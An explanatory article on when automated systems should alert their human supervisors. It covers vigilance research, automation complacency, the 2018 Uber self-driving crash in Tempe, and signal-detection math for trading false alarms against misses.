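# Alerting human supervisors of automated systems: when a system should report what it has detected

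## What an operator alert is and why supervisors need one

An operator alert is a signal that draws a supervisor's attention to a condition in the automated system they oversee. Process plants and hospitals usually call it an alarm. The supervisor may be a test driver in a self-driving car, an air traffic controller, a nurse with several patient monitors, a control-room operator in a refinery or someone overseeing an AI agent. The machine does the routine work, and the supervisor steps in when something goes wrong. A system that sends too few alerts leaves its supervisor unwarned, but supervisors who get too many learn to ignore them. Designers therefore have to decide which conditions deserve an alert, how much evidence should trigger one, how early it should come and what form it should take.

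### Supervisory control

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it as everything a human supervisor does when interacting, through a computer, with a complex and partly automatic process. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general instructions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer also closes a control loop by measuring the process through sensors and making corrections without waiting for the supervisor. The broader sense includes computers that only condense data for display, or that expand a command into detailed actions without acting on feedback.

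A household freezer with an electronic thermostat is a very small example of a supervised automated system. The owner sets it to −18 °C. A sensor measures the air inside, a controller starts and stops the compressor, and the owner goes for weeks without thinking about it. Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the experience. In *Automation*, a shorter essay, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The freezer's owner finishes planning and instructing in a minute on the first day, but monitoring continues for as long as there is food in the freezer.

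Sheridan and Hennessy argue that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, semi-autonomous system, and might be unable to weigh all the information even with full access to it. Ideally, then, the system would provide only the information a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the supervisor to conditions that may require attention and suggest what to do about them. The difficulty is that far more events may require attention than any supervisor wants to hear about.

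### The steps an alert has to complete

Suppose someone leaves the freezer door slightly open overnight. Eight things have to happen before the food is safe, and the machine handles the first four. The sensor has to register the rise in temperature. The controller has to classify the reading, since −9 °C might mean a failure or that somebody has just put the shopping in. A rule then determines whether and when to alert the owner to an abnormal reading. A sensible designer might add a delay so that brief warming doesn't trigger an alert. Finally, the freezer has to present the alert as a beep, a red light or a message on a phone.

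The owner has to carry out the remaining four steps. She has to notice the beep, which is unlikely if the freezer is in the garage and she is asleep upstairs. She has to believe it, which she may well not do if the freezer beeped twice last week for no reason. She has to understand it, because an open door, a dead compressor and a power cut need different remedies, and the same beep may signal any of them. Finally, she has to act while it can still help.

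Good sensors alone do not make a good alert, because small weaknesses add up along such a chain. If each of the eight steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about two times in three (0.95⁸). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. For example, a controller that judges badly also makes the owner less likely to believe it.

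A failure at any step leaves the same thawed food, so it is easy to blame the wrong part. Someone who learns only that the owner did nothing may think her careless, when the controller had recorded the warming but delayed the beep too long. That failure is an unreported detection, in which a system registers a hazard, or strong signs of one, but does not alert its supervisor in time. One occurred in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her but did not sound an alert to its operator until the last fraction of a second.

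### Why watching is not enough

Military experience suggests that asking a supervisor to keep watching is a poor substitute for alerts. During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines on their screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on monitoring tasks, recounts that they missed more and more of the blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research that followed.

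Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the Clock Test, which Mackworth built as a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

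*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy in Mackworth's study fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with the decline complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it occurring in the first 15. A rest fully restored performance in Mackworth's study. He also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more skips, but Shalev notes that this had no effect on performance. Reminding supervisors to stay alert after they miss a failure will therefore probably not help much.

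Researchers disagree about how large the decrement is. Shalev calls the decline drastic. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and judged the loss rapid but small for stationary signals. It was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to eye fatigue. He also complained that almost all the studies left out critical details of their conditions and that most gave participants little or no practice. The 10 percent figure is therefore not a fixed value for all people and conditions.

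For a designer, the detection rate at the start may matter more than its later decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from near 85 percent to about 75 percent. In the other two, they began at roughly 70 percent and ended a little above 50 percent, so even fresh observers missed between about one signal in seven and one in three across the three laboratories.

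Thirty signals an hour is a high rate, whereas a freezer may fail once in ten years. People detect signals less accurately when signals are less frequent, and the gap can widen with time. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants watched for targets in 110-second blocks. With sixteen targets per block, they missed 29 percent at first, and the miss rate then settled at about 17 percent. With only two targets per block, they missed 40 percent in the first block and 76 percent in the last. The researchers urge caution about any single block with so few targets, so the opposite directions of the two trends are better evidence than the 76 percent figure.

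Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from its background. They may also shift their criterion, so that they want more evidence before they report anything. *The vigilance decrement* seriously considers a third explanation, that people stop paying attention for a while, as when they look away, daydream or fall asleep. If that is even partly right, a clearer display will not be enough, and an alert must also be able to reach a person whose attention is elsewhere.

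Mackworth's participants mostly had one thing to watch. Supervisors often have other work, which makes them prone to automation complacency, meaning that they check an automated system less carefully than its real chance of failure warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. For example, a freezer owner who is cooking dinner for eight does not stop to read the thermometer. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. They found that automation bias, the tendency to follow an imperfect aid into error, also affects both groups, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

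Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency" because it passes a value judgement on the operator, and they cite Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who think operators may knowingly rely on an unreliable aid to keep their attention for other tasks. That seems reasonable for a busy person, at least where failures are rare and mild, but it means the supervisor will often be occupied with something else when a failure comes.

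### Hits, misses, false alarms and silence

At any moment the hazard is either present or absent, and the system either alerts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The food is warming | The food is safely frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **The freezer beeps** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The freezer is silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

The same four outcomes apply to the person and the machine together, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, and the combined outcome can differ from the machine's own. If the freezer beeps correctly and the owner sleeps through it, the result is a hit for the freezer but a miss for the household. If the alarm fails but the owner happens to notice a puddle, the household has a hit despite the freezer's miss. Testing the detector alone will not reveal either case.

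The table does not distinguish false alarms from nuisance alerts. A false alarm reports a hazard that does not exist, as when a faulty sensor reads −5 °C while the food is at −18 °C. A nuisance alert may be technically correct but requires no action from the person who gets it. For example, a freezer beeps while its owner has the door open to put away shopping. The air inside has warmed, but she knows why and is about to shut the door. A better sensor would fix the false alarm but not the nuisance alert, which needs a different rule about when to beep, such as a delay of a few minutes. An alarm system judged only on whether its alerts are true can therefore score very well while exasperating its operators with alerts they don't need.

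Common problem alarms in process plants include chattering alarms and stale alarms. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a chattering alarm as one that switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, and a stale alarm as one that stays on for an extended period, such as 24 hours. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm to hide it temporarily, but while it is shelved it will not warn them of a real hazard.

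People also draw conclusions from an alarm's silence. The owner can't tell a correct silence from a missed problem, so she will take both to mean that all is well. Before she had an alarm, she may have glanced at the thermometer whenever she fetched something, but she stops once the alarm is fitted. Human-factors researchers call this reliance, and they call responding to an alert that does sound compliance.

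Experiments show that an automated aid that sometimes fails can leave people worse off than having no aid. Alberdi and colleagues describe studies by Skitka and colleagues in which students did monitoring tasks modelled on aviation. Students with a reliable aid did better than those without one. But students whose aid occasionally failed were more likely to make errors than those without one, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and that every other instrument was completely reliable. Some of these were errors of omission, in which the aid gave no prompt and the participant did nothing.

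Alberdi and colleagues found that breast screening software, which marks areas of an X-ray that a specialist might otherwise overlook, reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others. Even readers who said they mistrusted the software could make more errors with it. One explanation they propose is that readers demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient if the software hasn't marked a borderline feature, which can change their decision even if they don't consciously trust the software.

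A supervisor therefore needs to know which problems the absence of an alert rules out. If the freezer's alarm runs on mains power, a power cut stops both the compressor and the alarm, and she can't tell from the silence whether the freezer is working. A battery in the alarm would fix that. So would a small light that goes out when the alarm loses power, provided she knows what the light is for.

### An alarm must call for a response

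In the process industries, a condition deserves an alarm if it is "a problem requiring operator action", according to the definition that the IChemE Safety Centre takes from the industry's standards. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks that every alarm be useful and relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry out that response before the situation escalates.

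A designer can test a proposed alarm by asking what the operator would do on hearing it. If the answer is "shut the door", the alarm passes. An alarm that reports that the compressor has started fails, because the compressor starts many times a day and the owner has nothing to do about it. That is status information, which belongs on a display or in a log, where she can look it up when, for instance, she is trying to work out why the alarm went off. The current temperature belongs there too, until it crosses a limit that she needs to do something about. A beep that waited until the food had thawed would come too late, because the only response left would be to throw the food away.

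Under HSE's principles, an alarm should direct attention to conditions that need timely "assessment or action", so going to look counts as a response. The system does not have to confirm the hazard or identify a remedy first. A test driver who hears that something unidentified is ahead knows enough to look up and put a foot over the brake.

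## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian detected, an operator not warned

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel. The fullest account of the crash is the final report of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

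The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, most recently at about 45 mph. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch both the road and the system, to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency.

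### The last six seconds

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (the tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's path, the software changed the car's plan.

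The timeline below combines the system's data with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car | Car comes out of a curve |
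| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Software recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | | | Operator looks up |
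| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also discarded her tracking history whenever her classification changed, so it treated her as a new object each time, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other." It treated them as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. When a classification lasted long enough to produce a moving prediction, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would, although she was walking across it.

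A correct classification alone would not have been enough. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

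After the one-second suppression, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still avoid the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the car travelled about 60 feet during the suppression, and it was then too late to avoid the collision within the braking limits. The system sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

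Vasquez had already looked up by then, so the alert can't have drawn her eyes back to the road. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms. An experimental system will sometimes identify hazards that don't exist, and the car might then brake or swerve violently. The worry is understandable given Uber's crash record. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though that doesn't show that false alarms caused any of them. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected that the delay reduced safety, particularly when combined with Uber's decision not to have the car brake hard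 to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

But Uber's reason explains the delay in braking much better than it explains the lack of a warning, because a false alert doesn't jolt the people in the car or surprise the driver behind. The car's alert equipment was also working on that trip. Some 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, though her response to a disengagement alert doesn't show how she would have reacted to a hazard warning.

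Uber relied instead on the operator to see the hazard unaided. It expected her to intervene only if a collision really was imminent, not because of a software error. She therefore had to judge much the same thing that the software was taking a second to check, without knowing that the check had begun.

### The operator Uber relied on

Video from inside the car contradicts that assumption. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest continuous look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

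According to the NTSB, the operator had put her personal phone in the console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction after she re-engaged the system 19 minutes before the crash.

Uber's records gave it reason to doubt that operators always watched the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, then retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But it checked in-car video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months before the crash.

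The operator was also alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining person more to do. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and might also have discouraged the first from watching television.

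The investigators called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. These descriptions are compatible. An operator may choose to watch a show because the car has already driven without her help 73 times.

### The warning that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. The braking conflict is no reason to disable the warning, though radar interference could have affected both the warning and the braking.

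Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even if the driver did nothing.

This is good evidence that the factory equipment would have helped, but the exact figures are less certain because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The pedestrian function was rated for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at nearly 45 mph when the simulated warning would have sounded. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard XC90. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before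 hitting it.

### Which rule would have sounded earlier?

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but for most of that time it did not judge her to be a hazard because it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and fully in its path at 1.2 seconds. An alert that required a predicted collision could not have sounded before then. Sounding the alert during action suppression would have warned the operator one second earlier, probably too late to avoid the crash, though it might have reduced the speed of the impact.

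An earlier alert would have had to rely on weaker evidence. The table applies six possible rules to the timeline.

| Sound an alert when | Seconds before impact | Likely unwanted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises an emergency | 1.2 | The false emergencies that worried Uber |
| An object is partly in the car's lane | 1.5 | Obstacles the car can safely steer around |
| An object near the path has changed class three times | Between 3.8 and 2.7 | Harmless objects that are hard to classify |
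| A pedestrian is in the road away from a crosswalk | Never | People waiting for the car to pass |
| Any object is in the road ahead | 5.6 | Almost every vehicle |
| The operator has looked away for three seconds | About 3 | Glances away from a safe road |

A rule to alert the operator to pedestrians would not have worked, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. An alert that depends on a correct classification fails when the classification is wrong. A rule covering any object in the road would have triggered an alert for her, but about 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of that road, and the operator would soon have wanted the alerts turned off.

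Under the class-change rule, if the software classifies an object ahead as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again, the operator should be alerted. The software may be wrong about what the object is or where it is going, which is a good reason to ask a person to look. However, the rule would need to count class changes for the same object, even though the software discarded that object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

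The usefulness of such a rule would have depended partly on how often it gave unwanted alerts. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. At one unwanted alert per lap, the fleet would have produced about 50,000 on this route, and Vasquez would have heard 73 before the night of the crash, about one every 23 minutes of driving. At one per mile, she would have heard more than 800, and at one per hundred laps, probably one or none. All three rates are hypothetical. An operator might take alerts seriously if they came every few months, but would probably start ignoring them long before the 800th.

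Uber could probably have estimated the real rate by applying the rule to recordings of earlier drives. Some of the alerts would have been useful, since operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. But it is easy to write a rule that catches a crash after studying its timeline, and this one would miss an object that the software classified wrongly but consistently.

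The last rule in the table depends on where the operator is looking, so the software does not need to interpret the road. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. With a three-second limit, it would have sounded several times in Vasquez's last few minutes of driving, and once more about three seconds before impact. The chime would have prompted her to look at the road, where Herzberg was, even though it would not have alerted her to Herzberg specifically.

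### What an attentive operator could have done

The strongest argument against putting most of the blame on the missing alert is that Vasquez could have seen Herzberg herself. Police returned to the site four days later, at the same time of night, with an officer in similar clothes holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car, could see that officer from 637 feet away. The test made the pedestrian easier to spot than Herzberg had been, because the driver was moving at 5 mph and knew to expect someone. But the investigators also found no obstruction and judged that the street lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough.

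The NTSB acknowledged that even a careful driver might not have noticed the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still in a curve. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, as she entered the next lane. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. They concluded that such an operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

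That finding matters because a person watching the road could have recognised the danger well before the software did, and before any alert that waited for the software to predict a collision. But Uber's design was still flawed, because it depended on the operator being attentive and had no effective way to make sure that she was.

The agency determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the agency traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

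### What changed at Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then it had removed action suppression, and its system would brake hard even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash. Uber had also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the priority of braking commands, so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on.

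The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber reported that a newer version, run on the crash data, classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. More accurate software would therefore have helped more than any of the alert rules above. But developers don't know in advance what the software will get wrong, so they still need an alert that can work when it makes a mistake.

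Uber also said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging, but driving a short loop at 25 mph is a much easier test than driving on Mill Avenue at 45 mph.

Many early accounts of the crash relied on the agency's preliminary report of May 2018, which differs from the final one. KQED's *NTSB: Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash* quotes the preliminary report's statement that the system "is not designed to alert the operator", and puts the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report gives 1.2 seconds and describes an alert that came only after action suppression had ended. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, but the final report shows that Uber's own system could brake in some emergencies, within its limits and after the one-second delay.

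### The legal outcomes

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County for a charging decision. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons. She added that the collision video probably didn't show events accurately, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

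Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

Vasquez's lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. One of them told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

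## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and rare hazards

Any rule that would have warned the Tempe operator sooner would also have given her more unwanted alerts. Every alerting system has a version of this trade-off, and engineers usually calculate it with signal detection theory, whose landmark text is a 1966 book by Green and Swets. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same mathematics applies to a person, a machine or the two together, so an engineer can measure all three on one scale.

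### Overlapping evidence

Suppose the freezer checks itself once a night, at 3 a.m., by averaging its air temperature over the previous hour. On ordinary nights the average is around −18 °C, but it varies because the compressor cycles and someone may have taken food out late. On nights when the door is ajar, the average is around −12 °C, with similar variation. Suppose both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so that about two readings in three fall within 2 °C of the middle.

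The two curves overlap. A reading of −15 °C could come from a warm ordinary night or a barely open door, and the controller can't distinguish the two from the reading alone. Any threshold the designer chooses will therefore produce some errors.

| Freezer beeps at or above | Hit rate (open doors that trigger a beep) | False-alarm rate (ordinary nights with a beep) |
|---|---|---|
| −16 °C | 97.7% | 15.9% |
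| −15 °C | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| −14 °C | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| −13 °C | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| −12 °C | 50.0% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so no row in the table is better than another on both. The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the same in every row. It is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations, which here is 6 ÷ 2, or 3. An engineer who has only test results can calculate it as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

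Better sensing is the only way to reduce both errors. If a better sensor halved the standard deviation to 1 °C, d′ would double to 6. A threshold of −15 °C would detect 99.9 percent of open doors and beep on only 0.1 percent of ordinary nights. A switch on the door might do even better, because it directly measures whether the door is open. Uber's improved software was a change of this kind.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, and better sensing raises the whole curve. A detector that beeped at random would lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves*, a short guide from the US Space Weather Prediction Center, treats a forecast that cannot rise above that diagonal as having no skill.

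A single accuracy figure doesn't show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the owner leaves the door ajar one night in 200, an alarm that never beeps is right 99.5 percent of the time. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, cited the limitations of "accuracy" to argue for ROC curves in medical imaging.

James Kuchar, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew one of these curves for the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots that they are flying towards terrain. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002) reproduce it in *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X and Related Surface Safety*, with the Boeing 767's threshold marked. In steep terrain that threshold produces a fairly high false-alarm rate, but a stricter one would miss more real hazards. Parasuraman and colleagues note that designers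 of safety-critical systems typically prefer a lax threshold to minimise misses.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The ROC curve shows which combinations of errors are available, but choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Let M be how much worse a miss is than a hit, and let A be how much worse a false alarm is than a correct silence. For any given reading, the freezer should beep when the probability of a hazard, multiplied by M, is at least as large as the probability of no hazard, multiplied by A. The expected harm from staying silent is then at least as large as the expected harm from beeping.

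Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, turns this into a threshold:

L ≥ [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (A ÷ M)

Here p is the base rate, so (1 − p) ÷ p is the odds against the hazard before anyone looks at the reading. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the reading is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. The threshold is higher when the hazard is rarer and lower when a miss does more harm.

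The owner leaves the door ajar one night in 200, so the odds against are 199 to 1. Suppose spoiled food would cost her $100, and she values the sleep lost to a needless 3 a.m. beep at $2. The threshold for L is then 199 × 2/100, or about 4. L is 1 at −15 °C, halfway between the two curves. It is multiplied by about 4.5 with each degree of warming and reaches 4 at roughly −14.1 °C.

At that threshold the freezer detects 85 percent of open doors and beeps on 2.5 percent of ordinary nights. If the owner always gets up when it beeps and saves the food, the errors cost her about $25 on average over 200 nights. They would cost about $33 at either −15 °C or −13 °C, and $100 if she had no alarm.

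Put more simply, the system should beep whenever the probability of the hazard, given the reading, is at least A ÷ (A + M). For the freezer, that threshold is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 percent, so an alert can be worth giving even if it is almost certainly false.

### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

The freezer owner doesn't know its hit rate or its false-alarm rate. She knows how often she has gone down to the garage and found the door open. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also follows from Bayes' rule:

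PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

The fraction of alerts that are true is the frequency of true alerts divided by the frequency of all alerts. At the threshold that minimizes expected loss, there are an average of 0.85 true alerts and about five false ones in 200 nights, so roughly one alert in seven is true.

When hazards are much rarer, a much smaller share of alerts are true. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and a detector has a 99 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. A million moments contain 100 hazards, and the detector alerts to 99 of them. It also alerts in 1 percent of the 999,900 safe moments, producing 9,999 false alarms. Just under 1 percent of the 10,098 alerts are therefore true. To make half of them true while keeping the hit rate at 99 percent, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

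The next table compares two ways of reducing false alarms. Better sensing could keep the hit rate at 99 percent, while raising the threshold alone lowers it. The hit rates for raised thresholds are calculated for bell curves like the freezer's.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts, if the hit rate stays at 99% | Hit rate, if only the threshold rises | True alerts, if only the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
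| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 94% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 65% | 87% |

Raising the threshold makes the alerts believable, but at the threshold in the last row, the system misses more than a third of the hazards. In the runway paper, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that a designer might aim for eight in ten alerts to be true, but warn that this may raise the miss rate unacceptably.

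They also consider a hypothetical warning system for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. US airports with control towers had about five incursions per million operations (take-offs and landings). A system that missed 1 in 1,000 potential collisions and gave a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 safe operations would produce about 1,005 alerts per million operations, 5 of them true. With a tenth as many false alarms, it would still produce 105 alerts, 5 of them true.

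Real systems have this problem too. The same paper estimates the share of true alerts from a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft en route, using three different figures for the tool's false-alarm rate. Even at the highest base rate considered, one conflict in ten cases, no more than 18 percent of alerts would be true.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. By then, engineers had developed reliable, cheap radars and accurate algorithms for particular types of crash, such as running into the car in front. The researchers showed that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of the alarms would signal a real one. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings, as experience with other technologies confirms. Their argument applies even when the equipment is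 good. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) reached the same conclusion about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

This helps explain why a system can pass its tests and still annoy its operators. Developers measure hit and false-alarm rates, often in trials with many staged hazards, while operators notice how many alarms are real (the PPV) in daily use, when most days have no hazard. Cazares's *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* describes this mismatch in military and homeland security equipment, where operators may ignore or turn off a system that tested well.

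A false-alarm rate also means little unless the reader knows how often the system makes a decision. If it decides once a night, a 1% rate would wake the freezer owner three or four times a year. If it decides once a minute, the same rate would mean about 14 beeps a day, though real false alarms tend to cluster, since a freezer that is a little warm at 3:00 is usually still a little warm at 3:01.

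Cazares proposes tiered systems as a remedy, in which a later test checks what an earlier one flagged. Suppose a second detector confirms 95 percent of the true alerts from the 1-in-10,000 example and only 1 percent of the false ones. The million moments then produce about 94 true alerts and 100 false ones, so the PPV rises from 1 percent to 48 percent, while the overall hit rate falls only from 99 to 94 percent. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. For example, two thermometers on the same freezer shelf would both give a false alarm if someone put a bag of warm shopping next to them.

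### The operator as a second detector

In most alerting systems, a person performs the second test. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed this arrangement for settings such as automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms. An automatic detector makes a preprogrammed decision about the process and alerts the operator, who then examines the situation and makes her own decision. The detector and operator form a two-stage system, and the threshold that is best for the detector alone can be wrong for the whole system.

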